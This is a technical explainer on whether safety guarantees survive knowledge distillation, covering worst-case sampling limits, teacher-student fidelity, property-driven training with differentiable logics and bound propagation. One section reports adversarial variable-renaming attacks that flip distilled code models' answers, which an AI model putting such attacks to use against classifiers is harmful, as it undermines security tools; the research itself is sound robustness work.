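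The permitted slope and the cell's width set the bump's maximum height. With m samples, we can keep the cells to a width of about m^(−1/d), so halving the error takes about 2^d times as many samples. Deeper networks can have higher bumps because each layer can multiply the slope.

Choosing each sample based on the earlier ones doesn't avoid this. As long as every sampled value is zero, the method chooses the same points as it would for the zero network, so a bump can still fit between them. For methods that choose points at random, Berner and colleagues show that at least half of the possible bump positions in their construction contain no samples. Sampling the function's derivatives as well doesn't help, because they are also zero outside the bump. A faster computer wouldn't help either, because the samples don't contain the necessary information.

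Average error is much easier to control than worst-case error. A bump in a tiny cell adds almost nothing to the average, so a method can miss the bump and still achieve a small average error. By standard results in learning theory, the number of samples needed for a small mean squared error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Finding the network that best fits those samples may still take an impractical amount of computing.

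Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, extend the argument to functions that small networks can approximate extremely well. They assume that the uniform error of the best network with n weights falls as n^(−α). However large α is, no method that learns from N samples can guarantee a uniform error that falls faster than about N^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. With five inputs, 32 times as many samples would at best halve the guaranteed error. This limit applies even when the samples are free of noise, as a teacher's outputs are. There may therefore be a small student that matches its teacher everywhere but no practical way to find it from samples alone.

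### How far does the theorem reach?

This worst-case result shows that every sampling method fails on at least one function in the class. Berner and colleagues leave open whether such failures are typical, and the result covers only ReLU networks.

The enormous sample counts depend on how steep the networks may be. With five inputs and seven layers of weights, as in the aircraft networks, and an error again limited to 1/1024, the formula requires about 46 million samples if the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer can be as large as 2. If that limit is lowered to 1, the formula requires less than one sample, which is no constraint at all. Berner and colleagues note that when the limits on weights are strict, the exponential growth appears only at very small values of ε.

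They also prove an upper limit of the form m ≤ C^d · ε^(−d), where C depends on the largest slope that the class permits. Sampling the function on a grid and using the nearest sample everywhere else achieves this limit. A known, moderate slope can therefore make uniform accuracy practical for functions with only a few inputs, but a grid over hundreds of pixels remains impossible.

Prior knowledge can make the number of samples needed much smaller still. For example, m samples determine any polynomial of degree less than m in one variable exactly. In *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, Adcock and Dexter (2020) compared trained ReLU networks with a method that assumes the target is close to a combination of a few polynomials. On very smooth functions, the polynomial method reliably reached six or seven correct digits, while the networks seldom got beyond four. The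 polynomial method did poorly on functions with jumps, where its assumption is false. Someone distilling a controller may know that its output varies smoothly with speed, but there is no comparable description of a network that classifies photographs.

*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) shows how to recover almost any ReLU network with one hidden layer exactly, and many with two, from a polynomial number of chosen queries. This seems at first to contradict the theorem. The algorithm searches along a line through the input space, repeatedly halving the interval to find the points where the slope of the network's output changes. Each of these points reveals the weights of a neuron, up to a few ambiguities that the algorithm then resolves.

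Their assumptions exclude hidden spikes. On a line, they assume that no two pieces of the function follow the same formula, but the student in the example outputs the same constant on both sides of its spike, so a search that compares the two sides finds no difference and misses the spike. For two hidden layers, they also assume that the output always responds to changes in the first layer, but the bump in Berner and colleagues' proof is flat almost everywhere. Tiny random changes to the weights usually remove coincidences like the matching constants on the line. The algorithm for two hidden layers also needs a first layer no wider than the number of inputs, so it can't be used on the aircraft networks, with 50 neurons for five inputs. Ordinary distillation doesn't search for changes of slope, because it trains on whatever inputs the developer has collected.

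The theorem also applies only to methods that learn about the teacher solely through samples, and this limit matters more for safety. A developer who has the teacher's and student's weights can use a verifier to bound their outputs over a whole region at once. The search may still be slow, but the number of samples no longer limits what it can establish.

### What happens when networks are actually trained

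Berner and colleagues also tested ordinary distillation on small networks. They made 40 teachers with one or three inputs, five layers, a width of 32 and random weights between −0.5 and 0.5. Students trained on between 100 and 100,000 random samples. The researchers varied the students' width, the batch size and the random seed, for a total of 8,640 training runs, and compared each student with its teacher at about 16.8 million random points. For each sample size, they reported the error of the best training set-up on the teacher for which its error was largest.

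The largest error was clearly higher than the average errors. With one input, it seemed to level off as the amount of data grew. In one case with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027, while the root-mean-square error was 0.00039 and the mean absolute error was 0.00024. Spikes in the teacher between the samples caused this difference.

Here the teacher had the spikes and the student smoothed them away, the reverse of the earlier example. This can be just as dangerous, because a teacher may need to respond differently in a narrow band of situations. The turn advisories in the aircraft table occupy narrow regions of this kind. A student trained on samples that miss the band will respond there as it does in the surrounding situations. The experiment covers only small networks with random weights and at most three inputs, so it can't show how often this happens in practice.

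In another demonstration, Berner and colleagues trained a 22-layer network on 1,000 random samples of the function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). Its mean absolute error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times higher. The samples contained enough information to avoid such a large error, but training didn't use it. The function is smooth, and joining neighbouring samples with straight lines would usually keep the error below about 0.03.

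Adcock and Dexter saw a more extreme version of the same problem when their networks were too wide and deep. Training could reduce the loss almost to the limit of the computer's precision, yet the networks overfitted badly and showed irregularities between the training points. A large uniform error can therefore arise even with ample data, because the optimiser can settle on a network that fits the training points but is inaccurate between them.

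### Smoother networks and worst-case training

Part of the difficulty may come from the ReLU itself. Ding and colleagues study ReLU networks fitted by least squares to noisy data. They assume a smooth target, evenly spread inputs and a fixed limit on the networks' slope, which rules out wild overfitting as the explanation. With n samples and d input variables, the root-mean-square error can fall at the best possible rate while the uniform error, the largest error at any input, falls no faster than n^(−1/(d+1)). For eight input variables and a target with about eight bounded derivatives, halving the root-mean-square error takes about 8 times as much data, while halving the uniform error takes at least 512 times as much in the worst case.

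They attribute this to the kinks in ReLU networks, which prevent the student from benefiting from the smoothness of its target. Smooth alternatives such as the sigmoid linear unit (SiLU), which resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner, give better guarantees. When the number of samples rose from 512 to 2,048 in one of their simulations with eight inputs, the ReLU network's root-mean-square error fell from 0.69 to 0.29, but its largest error fell only from 2.09 to 1.51. With SiLU units in the same layout, the root-mean-square error fell from 0.72 to 0.26 and the largest error from 1.92 to 1.18. The largest errors were measured over 10,000 random test points, so the true uniform errors may be higher. The networks also had only four layers of four units and were learning from noisy measurements. The results suggest that a smooth student is a sensible choice, but an error of 1.18 is still far too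 large for a useful guarantee.

Another option is adversarial training. Before each update, it moves every training input a short distance to the point where the network's error is largest. Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, finds that the ordinary version fails when the task is to predict a number. Each moved input keeps its original label, so the network learns the wrong value, and more data does not remove this bias. Imaizumi corrects this by first estimating a suitable label for each moved input. The uniform error then falls at the best possible rate for smooth targets.

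Distillation could supply those labels directly, because the teacher can process the moved inputs too. However, Imaizumi's guarantee assumes that the program finds the exact worst point near each sample and the exact minimum of the loss. In practice, the program searches by following the slope of the error, and a flat student with one narrow spike has no slope to follow until the search reaches the spike.

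### Matching what the loss measures

More samples and smoother networks only help with quantities that the loss compares. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, gives a general account of what it leaves out. Evaluations of distillation often rely on what Wang calls the retention assumption: if the student's score on the main metric is close to the teacher's, its other relevant capabilities must be close too. With m for the metric, T for the teacher, S for the student and c_i for any other capability that matters, this is the inference from

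m(S) ≈ m(T) to c_i(S) ≈ c_i(T)

The inference is invalid because two systems can get the same score while differing in their confidence, in the inputs they get wrong or in when they refuse to answer. Training has the same blind spot. Wang writes the distillation objective as

minimise over S: E_{x∼D} [ d(φ(T, x), φ(S, x)) ]

D is the distribution of training inputs, φ is the quantity that the developer compares, such as an answer or a list of logits, and d measures the difference. Φ stands for everything about a model's behaviour that could matter, and P is the projection that keeps only the compared part. Training makes PΦ(S, x) close to PΦ(T, x) on inputs from D, but Φ(S, x) and Φ(T, x) can still differ in the parts that P discards. Wang therefore describes distillation as a lossy projection.

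A close match on data can miss a safety violation in two ways. The match covers only the sampled inputs, so the student's output can still spike at other inputs. The match may also leave out the output that the property concerns. For instance, the soft-target loss doesn't change when the same constant is added to all of the student's logits. If those logits are all exactly 2,000 higher than the teacher's, a rule that no raw score may exceed 1,500 can hold for the teacher and fail for the student on every input, and unlimited data wouldn't correct this.

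Wang proposes measuring the discarded part directly. For a capability c, with its own measure φ_c and a set of difficult inputs D_c, the "off-metric loss" is

Δ_c = E_{x∼D_c} [ d_c(φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x)) ]

This is a useful check because D_c can concentrate on the property's region, where ordinary test data may be sparse. But it is still an average, and a safety property depends on the maximum of d_c over the region. If D_c covers the interval from 0 to 1 evenly and d_c is the squared difference, the student with the spike has an off-metric loss of only 0.00003.

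A difference from the teacher isn't always harmful. Wang accepts that a student may correct its teacher's faults, and the drone networks that outperformed their table in closed loop may be an example. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* is a position paper, and its list of 50 publications is illustrative rather than systematic. Its logical point doesn't depend on that list, because a single counterexample, such as the spike, refutes the retention assumption.

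The teacher's proof does carry over if, everywhere in the region, the student differs from the teacher by less than the teacher's margin on the output that the property restricts. In the example, a proof that the two outputs never differ by as much as 0.1 would rule out the spike. That proof has to come from a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the outputs or from a verifier, not from a test score.

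## How closely do students copy their teachers in practice?

The limit on uniform error concerns inputs that the student never sees in training. Ordinary students often disagree with their teachers even on inputs they have trained on. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured this disagreement and separated two quantities that are easily confused. Accuracy is how often the student gives the correct answer. Fidelity is how often it gives the teacher's answer:

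fidelity = (1/n) Σ_i 1[top class of s(x_i) = top class of t(x_i)]

One measure of how closely a student copies its teacher is how often the two choose the same class. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a teacher classified 74.8% of test images correctly and its student 75.3%, but the two chose different classes for 14.5% of the images.

A student can have high fidelity without having copied its teacher. A network with 75% accuracy and one with 95% accuracy must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if they are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues therefore also distilled students from an unrelated teacher. In many cases, these students agreed with the original teacher nearly as often as its own students did.

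### Why fidelity stays low

Most of their tests used image networks called ResNets, and many used self-distillation, in which student and teacher have the same architecture. A perfect copy is possible in self-distillation, because the student could have exactly the teacher's weights. With a small network for handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images once it had enough data. With a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set.

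A lack of capacity can't explain this result, since the student and teacher were the same size. Capacity also mattered little when the teacher was an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. Doubling the student's depth raised its agreement with the teacher by at most 2 to 3 percentage points.

More varied data increased agreement only slightly. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, a student trained with ordinary flips and crops of the training images agreed with it 84.5% of the time. The best of many other ways of altering the images raised agreement to 86%, and using images that the teacher had not trained on gave about 85%.

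Students failed to match their teachers mainly because of optimisation. When Stanton and colleagues rotated, flipped and recoloured the training images, a self-distilled student agreed with its teacher on only about 60% of the images it was being trained on. A smaller ResNet reached 79% agreement on its training images after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. They then started students partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way along still reached a poor solution, but those that started three-eighths of the way along reached nearly 100% agreement, which showed that a good solution existed and that training from a random start hadn't found it. A smaller student usually can't be started this way, because its weights don't correspond to the teacher's.

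Developers can add training inputs that a safety property covers, to show the student how the teacher responds to them. The gain is limited, though, because a larger and more varied training set also makes it harder for the student to match the teacher on that set, as Stanton and colleagues found.

Fidelity is still worth pursuing. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that on small datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more accuracy from distillation. Agreement never reached 100% in those experiments either.

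### What the teacher's signal adds

A student may agree with its teacher because of the teacher's signal, similar training data or a shared starting point. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) separated these influences with two controls in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. One control network started from the same weights as the teacher but trained only on the labels, with the data in a different order. The other trained with the distillation loss, but its teacher gave every class the same probability. The distillation loss weighted the teacher's signal by α and the labels by 1 − α, with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

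The researchers trained 4,189 networks on images, audio and text, usually ten students for each setting. They counted transfer as statistically supported only if distilled students were significantly closer to the teacher than both controls on most of four similarity measures. The table gives one of these measures, the percentage of test inputs on which a network's answer differs from the teacher's. The students have α = 0.9, and the uniform-target column shows the result for the best of the three weights.

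| Data and networks | Labels only | Uniform target | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, self-distillation | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| TinyImageNet, self-distillation | 15.3 | 19.0 | 15.1 |
| The same, teacher trained on distorted images | 19.6 | 19.5 | 13.6 |
| Spoken commands, self-distillation | 14.4 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| Shakespeare text, self-distillation | 24.6 | 24.2 | 18.2 |
| TinyImageNet, smaller student | 49.8 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
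| ImageNet, smaller student | 26.4 | 25.9 | 23.5 |
| Shakespeare text, smaller student | 25.2 | 25.2 | 21.4 |

The teacher's signal made a clear difference for speech and text but almost none for the ordinary TinyImageNet teacher. That teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly and with very high confidence, so its outputs on those images were nearly identical to the labels and gave the student little information about how this teacher differed from any other accurate network. When the researchers trained the teacher on randomly distorted images, it fitted its training data less exactly, and its students copied it more closely.

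In many of the image and audio tests, networks trained towards the uniform target were the most accurate. Softening the labels can therefore improve accuracy without any information from a teacher, so a distilled student's good test score is weak evidence that it has inherited the teacher's other properties.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Mason-Williams and colleagues also measured agreement separately on inputs the teacher got right and inputs it got wrong. In the self-distillation test on Shakespeare text, distillation raised agreement by just over 2 percentage points where the teacher was right and by as much as 10 where it was wrong. The same imbalance appeared wherever transfer was substantial, and it grew as the researchers widened the student. Between 10% and 100% of the teacher's width, the gain in agreement became about 2.4 times as large where the teacher was right and more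 than five times as large where it was wrong.

Some of this imbalance is expected, because two reasonably accurate networks already agree on most inputs that the teacher gets right. Agreement has less room to rise on those inputs, and the comparison does not adjust for this. Still, a test with a planted mistake shows that students do copy errors. The researchers trained a teacher on text in which every "the" had been changed to "tha". On clean prompts, the teacher wrote "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times. Students trained with α = 0.9 averaged 436 uses of "tha" and 344 of "the", while controls trained on labels alone averaged 106 and 665. At α = 0.1, the students were no more likely than the controls to write "tha".

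The loss itself explains why the weight on the teacher matters so much. At temperature 1, its gradient with respect to the student's logit for a wrong class k is

∂L/∂z_k = s_k − α · t_k

where s_k and t_k are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to that class. Training therefore moves s_k towards α · t_k. Suppose a safety property forbids an answer to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.6, and the teacher gives the correct answer 0.4. With α = 0.9, the student's targets are 0.54 for the forbidden answer and 0.46 for the correct one, so a student that fits them perfectly breaks the rule. With α = 0.5 the targets are 0.30 and 0.70, and the label corrects the teacher. A controller distilled only from its teacher's outputs has no labels to correct it.

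A teacher that barely meets the safety property leaves so little margin that the student must copy it very closely to stay safe, and training often doesn't achieve this. Wang describes such losses as damage at the boundary of a capability. In this description, the student keeps the core of the teacher's behaviour but distorts the regions where reliability is most in doubt.

### Tests on distilled code models

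Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, looked for such differences in language models that analyse code. Their teachers, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, were trained either to recognise when two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection) or to detect security flaws in functions (vulnerability prediction). The students came from three published distillation methods, Compressor, AVATAR and MORPH. Compressor shrinks CodeBERT from 476 MB to 3 MB. Most students were within about 3 percentage points of their teacher's accuracy.

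The testing framework MetaCompress gives the same inputs to the teacher and the student. It checks whether the student chooses the same label as the teacher, gives similar probabilities, stays confident where the teacher is confident, and is right about as often as the teacher at each level of the teacher's confidence. The labels differed on 3–7% of inputs for clone detection and 29–36% for vulnerability prediction, where two unrelated classifiers with the same accuracy (about 60%) would be expected to differ on about 48%.

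The paper's headline figure of up to 62% behavioural discrepancy comes from the confidence check on one GraphCodeBERT student, and covers only the functions on which the teacher was at least 90% confident. The student failed the check if it chose a different label or if its own confidence was below 90%, so 62% is not the rate at which it gave a different answer. In one example from the paper, both models label a function vulnerable, but the teacher gives that label a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.51.

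When a teacher's confidence is low, a small difference in probability can change the label. In a test of a CodeBERT student made by AVATAR on vulnerability prediction, the teacher's confidence never reached 80%, the lowest threshold the researchers tried. The student's probabilities stayed within the permitted distance of the teacher's on nearly every function, but its label differed on 29% of them.

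Before designing MetaCompress, Awal and colleagues attacked the networks by renaming variables and functions in the input programs, which leaves the programs' behaviour unchanged. Giving the same answer after every such renaming is a safety property, like robustness to small changes in an image. For CodeBERT on clone detection, one attack changed the answer on 16.9% of the inputs that the teacher had originally classified correctly. For the AVATAR student, the figure was 48.6%, although the student's accuracy was only 3.6 percentage points lower than the teacher's.

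The paper reports an "up to 285% greater" drop in performance for students than for teachers. The student's rate above is about 2.9 times the teacher's, the highest ratio among the published attack results. The 285% therefore seems to be this ratio rather than the increase, which is closer to 190%.

The teacher also broke the rule, so distillation made an existing weakness worse. The effect varied by task. On vulnerability prediction, renaming attacks succeeded about equally often against the GraphCodeBERT teacher and its students, at rates of 80–89%. On clone detection, one attack succeeded on 55.8% of inputs against the teacher but only 43.6% against its MORPH student.

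MORPH, introduced in *Metamorphic Based Many Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code related Tasks* (2025), was designed to address this weakness. The paper found that compressed code models were four times less robust than the originals to small changes, such as replacing a parameter's name with a synonym. MORPH therefore includes altered code in the distillation. The attacks that Awal and colleagues used are harder to withstand because they query the network repeatedly and use its outputs to choose each change. For CodeBERT on clone detection, the attack that succeeded on 48.6% of inputs against the AVATAR student still succeeded on 33.2% against the MORPH student, about twice its success rate against the teacher.

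### Does a small student have room for a smooth fit?

The students in Stanton and colleagues' tests were about as large as their teachers, while those in Compressor are more than a hundred times smaller than theirs. Capacity may matter more at that scale. For instance, when Shriver and colleagues distilled the DAVE-2 steering network, a very small student copied it much less accurately than a larger one did.

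Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a theoretical reason to expect that small networks will also be steeper. Consider a network with p weights that fits n training examples with d input values each. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

√(n · d / p)

A network can fit n examples with roughly n weights, but fitting them smoothly takes about n · d weights, where d is the number of input values per example. For 50,000 examples with 100 input values each, that means 50,000 weights versus 5 million. The theorem assumes that the labels contain random noise, that the network's training error is below the noise level, and that the inputs are suitably spread out, as in a high-dimensional bell curve.

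A teacher's outputs contain no random noise, so the theorem doesn't imply that every small student must be steep. If the teacher always outputs 0.9, a student with a single adjustable number can copy it with a slope of zero. The theorem does apply when the teacher has memorised noisy labels and the student reproduces its outputs on the same inputs, because the student has then fitted the same noise with fewer weights. If the student has a hundredth of the teacher's weights, its minimum Lipschitz constant is ten times as high. The student can avoid this by not copying the memorised noise, but this lowers its fidelity. A large student can also be steep, because the formula gives only a lower limit on steepness.

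A student can be limited in its form as well as its size. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) distilled ordinary networks into students built from logic gates. Such a student compares each numerical input with learned thresholds, passes the resulting yes-or-no values through gates such as AND and OR, and counts how many of the final gates support each class. People can read its decisions directly. On 20 tabular datasets, distillation improved accuracy by varying amounts, up to 15%, and some students did better than their teachers.

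This evidence covers accuracy and cost, not safety properties. The student also isn't smooth, even though it has few parts. Its output stays constant between thresholds and can jump when an input crosses one, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant across a jump. Its advantage is that an engineer can see where the jumps are.

### Can a simpler student be better behaved?

A student that doesn't copy its teacher closely can improve on it, because a simpler function may leave out the teacher's faults. In most of the closed-loop tests, the drone networks had better guaranteed separation than the lookup table they replaced, and some code students were harder to attack than their teachers. Stanton and colleagues point out that a self-distilled student can be more accurate than its teacher only by failing to match it.

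However, a simple student that smooths over a narrow band in its teacher's behaviour may remove either memorised noise or a necessary exception, such as the turn that avoids a collision. The attacks on code models also show that a much smaller network can be more fragile than the one it replaces.

A proof about the teacher also doesn't carry over to a student that improves on it, since the proof covers only behaviour that the student has kept. The drone networks are good evidence for simpler students because Irfan and colleagues analysed the networks themselves in closed loop rather than relying on their agreement with the table.

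## Can the property be added to the distillation loss?

A developer who knows the safety property can add a penalty for breaking it to the distillation loss. The student then trains to minimise

L_total = L_distill + λ · P

where L_distill measures the student's distance from the teacher, P is the property term and λ is its weight. Computing P takes neither a label nor a teacher, because the rule alone decides which outputs are acceptable. Researchers call this property-driven training. The main tests so far trained networks on labelled data, not on a teacher's outputs, but the property term would be the same in distillation.

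For a rule that the output must stay at or below a limit c, the usual penalty at an input x is the hinge

h(x) = max(0, s(x) − c)

The hinge penalty is max(0, s(x) − c) for an upper limit c on the output s(x), and max(0, c − s(x)) for a lower limit. Under the aircraft rule that the score for clear of conflict must not exceed 1,500, a score of 1,520 has a penalty of 20 and a score of 1,499 has none. While the student breaks this rule, the penalty has a slope of 1 with respect to the output, so each update pushes the output down at that input. Once the output reaches the limit, the slope is zero and only the distillation loss still has an effect. The student may therefore end up exactly at the limit, where a tiny error at a neighbouring input breaks the rule. Replacing c with c − m in the upper-limit penalty trains the student to stay at least m below the limit.

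### Rules with "and", "or" and "implies"

Most of the aircraft rules compare several scores. A differentiable logic is a set of instructions for turning such a rule into a penalty with usable gradients. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, introduced the best-known one for neural networks:

| Rule | DL2 penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a ≠ b | A constant if a = b, otherwise 0 |
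| A and B | P(A) + P(B) |
| A or B | P(A) × P(B) |
| not A | Rewrite A as its opposite: "not a ≤ b" becomes "b < a" |
| A implies B | Penalty for "not A, or B" |

Penalties are never negative, so the sum of two penalties is zero only if both are zero. Their product is zero if either one is. Fischer and colleagues conclude that a rule's penalty is zero exactly when the rule holds at the given input.

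The rule that clear of conflict must never have the worst score is an "or", as Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*. At least one of the four turns must have a higher score. With y₀ for clear of conflict and y₁ to y₄ for the turns, and ignoring ties, the penalty is

P = max(0, y₀ − y₁) × max(0, y₀ − y₂) × max(0, y₀ − y₃) × max(0, y₀ − y₄)

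If y₀ is 0.1 above each of the others, P is 0.0001. If it is 10 above each, P is 10,000. A violation 100 times as large has a penalty 100 million times as large, so it is hard to find one weight λ that suits both.

"Implies" has a related problem. For the rule "if x ≤ 0.5, then s(x) ≤ 1", DL2 multiplies the distance from x to the border at 0.5 by the size of the violation. At x = 0.499, an output of 2 breaks the rule by a full unit but has a penalty of only 0.001. It is safer to leave the input condition out of the formula and evaluate the output condition only at inputs that satisfy it. Fischer and colleagues do this when they search for counterexamples, because a search over both conditions in one formula tends to optimize one and neglect the other.

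The units of a constraint also affect its penalty. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints*, note that DL2 penalises "21,000 ≤ 20,000" a thousand times as heavily as "21 ≤ 20". Dividing the difference between the two numbers by the sum of their absolute values makes the penalties equal. The wording of a rule matters as well, since stating the same requirement twice with DL2's "and" doubles its penalty.

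Fuzzy logics, which are much older, give every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In Gödel's version, the truth of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values, so "0.1 and 0.9" is no truer than "0.1 and 0.2", and training gets no signal from the larger value. Łukasiewicz's version uses max(0, a + b − 1), which is 0 for half of all possible inputs and gives no signal there. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) gives the true statement "not 5 ≤ 3" a truth value of only 0.25, so a network can obey a rule and still be penalized. Ślusarz and colleagues also could not prove Łukasiewicz's version sound.

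Some of these defects are unavoidable. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no version of "and" can have all three of these desirable features: "A and A" equals A, grouping the parts differently doesn't change the result, and improving any part improves the whole. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) used a proof assistant to check the properties of several logics, and repaired errors they found in the published proofs.

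Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, test a newer logic, QLL, that keeps the last two features and gives up the first. It uses the signed violation v = a − b for the rule a ≤ b, which is negative when the rule holds with room to spare. The connectives are smooth versions of the maximum and minimum:

v(A and B) = (1/p) · log(e^(p·v_A) + e^(p·v_B))

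v(A or B) = −(1/p) · log(e^(−p·v_A) + e^(−p·v_B))

Every part has some influence on the gradient, and the formulas approach the exact maximum and minimum as p grows. At a finite p they are slightly wrong. With p = 5 and two conditions each broken by 0.1, the "or" has a value of −0.04, which wrongly counts as satisfied. The signed violation also keeps falling as the student gains margin beyond what the rule requires, so minimizing it could move the student away from a teacher whose own margin is smaller but sufficient.

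Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that DL2's guarantee applies only when the penalty is exactly zero, which they say never happens in practice. They prove an exact link between the loss in their logic and a graded measure of how far a rule holds, but only for rules without "for every". A safety property always contains "for every", so the developer still has to choose the inputs at which to compute the penalty.

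### Samples, searches and bounds

The ideal property term would be the worst violation anywhere in the region X:

P_true = max over x in X of h(x)

Computing the property's loss term exactly means solving the verification problem again after every update, so developers use a substitute. The simplest is the average of the hinge over random inputs drawn from X, which takes little compute but can miss a violation that occurs only in a small part of X.

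Projected gradient descent uses gradients to search for inputs that violate the property. It starts at a random point in X, calculates how the violation changes with each input value, takes a small step in the direction that makes it worse and moves any value that has left the region back to the border. It repeats this for a few dozen steps, usually from several starting points. Training then updates the weights using the worst input found. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues extended the method from small boxes around training examples to any box of inputs, which is the form the aircraft rules need. Regions with slanted borders, such as "above the line y = −x", can't be described as boxes.

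The search for an input that breaks the rule needs a gradient to follow, but a hinge penalty has none where the rule holds. Fischer and colleagues therefore minimise the penalty for the opposite rule. For "s(x) ≤ 1", the opposite is "s(x) > 1", whose penalty shrinks as the output rises from 0.5 towards 1. The search can still miss a narrow spike if the student's output is otherwise flat.

Bound propagation covers the whole region X at once. If U is the guaranteed upper limit on the student's output over X, the property term is max(0, U − c). U is computed from sums, products and maxima, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to lower it.

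| Where the penalty comes from | What zero proves | What a positive value proves |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs in the region | The rule holds at those inputs | The rule is broken |
| Worst input found by search | The rule holds at the inputs visited | The rule is broken |
| Limit from bound propagation | The rule holds in the whole region, up to rounding | Nothing by itself |

These entries apply to an exact penalty such as the hinge. The worst violation found by sampling or search is never larger than P_true, and the penalty from bound propagation is never smaller. Each value applies only to the weights it was computed for. A penalty of zero halfway through training doesn't guarantee that the final student has the property, so the developer has to compute the bound again after training.

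*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes translating a rule into a loss as the weakest form of property-based training. It adds that training with interval bounds gives stronger guarantees but usually handles a narrower range of properties.

### A penalty on a student that obeys the rule

A small example shows how bound propagation can penalise a safe student. Take

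s(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and the rule s(x) ≥ −0.5. If x₁ is at least x₂, the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Otherwise the second ReLU is inactive and the output is x₁ + x₂. Neither can be negative, so the true minimum is 0 and the rule holds with a margin of 0.5.

Interval bound propagation gives a different answer:

- x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], and so does its ReLU.
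- x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so its ReLU lies in [0, 1].
- The difference lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

The guaranteed minimum is −1, and the penalty is max(0, −0.5 − (−1)) = 0.5. An output of −1 would require x₁ + x₂ = 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0, and also x₁ − x₂ = 1, which happens only when x₁ is 1. That combination is impossible, but interval arithmetic allows it.

Training would try to remove this penalty by changing a student that needs no repair. Suppose that the teacher is the function above and that training can change only the size v of the second unit's output weight:

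s_v(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − v · ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The interval minimum is now −v, so setting v = 0.5 gives a penalty of zero and a valid proof. It also changes the student's output at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 from 0 to 0.5. This makes the student less faithful to the teacher, even though the student already obeyed the rule before the change.

Better bounds avoid this loss. Cutting the square in half at x₁ = 0.5 and bounding each half separately gives a minimum of −0.5 in both, which is just enough. Linear bound propagation gets the same result without a cut. On the range from −1 to 1, the ReLU of x₁ − x₂ lies below the line (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so

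s(x) ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5

Both methods take more computation, and the developer pays for it at every training step.

### Choosing the weight

The same example shows the effect of λ. If the training inputs are spread evenly over the square, the mean squared error between s_v and the teacher is (1 − v)²/12, and the total loss is

L_total = (1 − v)²/12 + λ · max(0, v − 0.5)

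For λ below 1/12, the minimum is at v = 1 − 6λ. At λ = 0.05 this gives v = 0.7, a poor compromise because the student has moved away from its teacher and still has a penalty of 0.2. Once λ reaches 1/12, v is 0.5 and the penalty is zero. Raising λ further changes nothing here, but it can in a real network, because many parameters affect both terms and training may settle in a poor solution.

A squared hinge would be smoother, but its slope vanishes as the violation shrinks, so in this example no finite weight would bring the penalty to zero. For a safety property, the plain hinge or an extra margin is the better choice.

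Developers can also set λ automatically. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan found the weight so hard to tune in their earlier experiments that the difficulty distorted the comparison between logics, so they switched to GradNorm, which adjusts the weights of the loss terms during training. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues set λ in proportion to the ratio of the two gradients' lengths. If the prediction loss has a gradient of length 2 and the property term one of length 50, a ratio of 0.04 gives them equal influence. Equal influence on each step is a convenient starting point, but it doesn't ensure that the trained student satisfies the rule. A developer who needs the rule to hold should choose λ by checking finished students with a verifier.

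### When the teacher breaks the rule

If the teacher obeys the rule everywhere in the region, a perfect copy minimises both terms, at least when P is the true worst violation. If the teacher breaks it, no student can minimise both. Suppose the limit is 1 and the teacher outputs 1.2 at some input. The loss there is

(s − 1.2)² + λ · max(0, s − 1)

With λ = 0.2 the best output is 1.1, so the student still breaks the rule. It reaches the limit only when λ is at least 0.4, twice the size of the teacher's violation. The required weight therefore depends on the teacher's largest violation, which the developer may not know.

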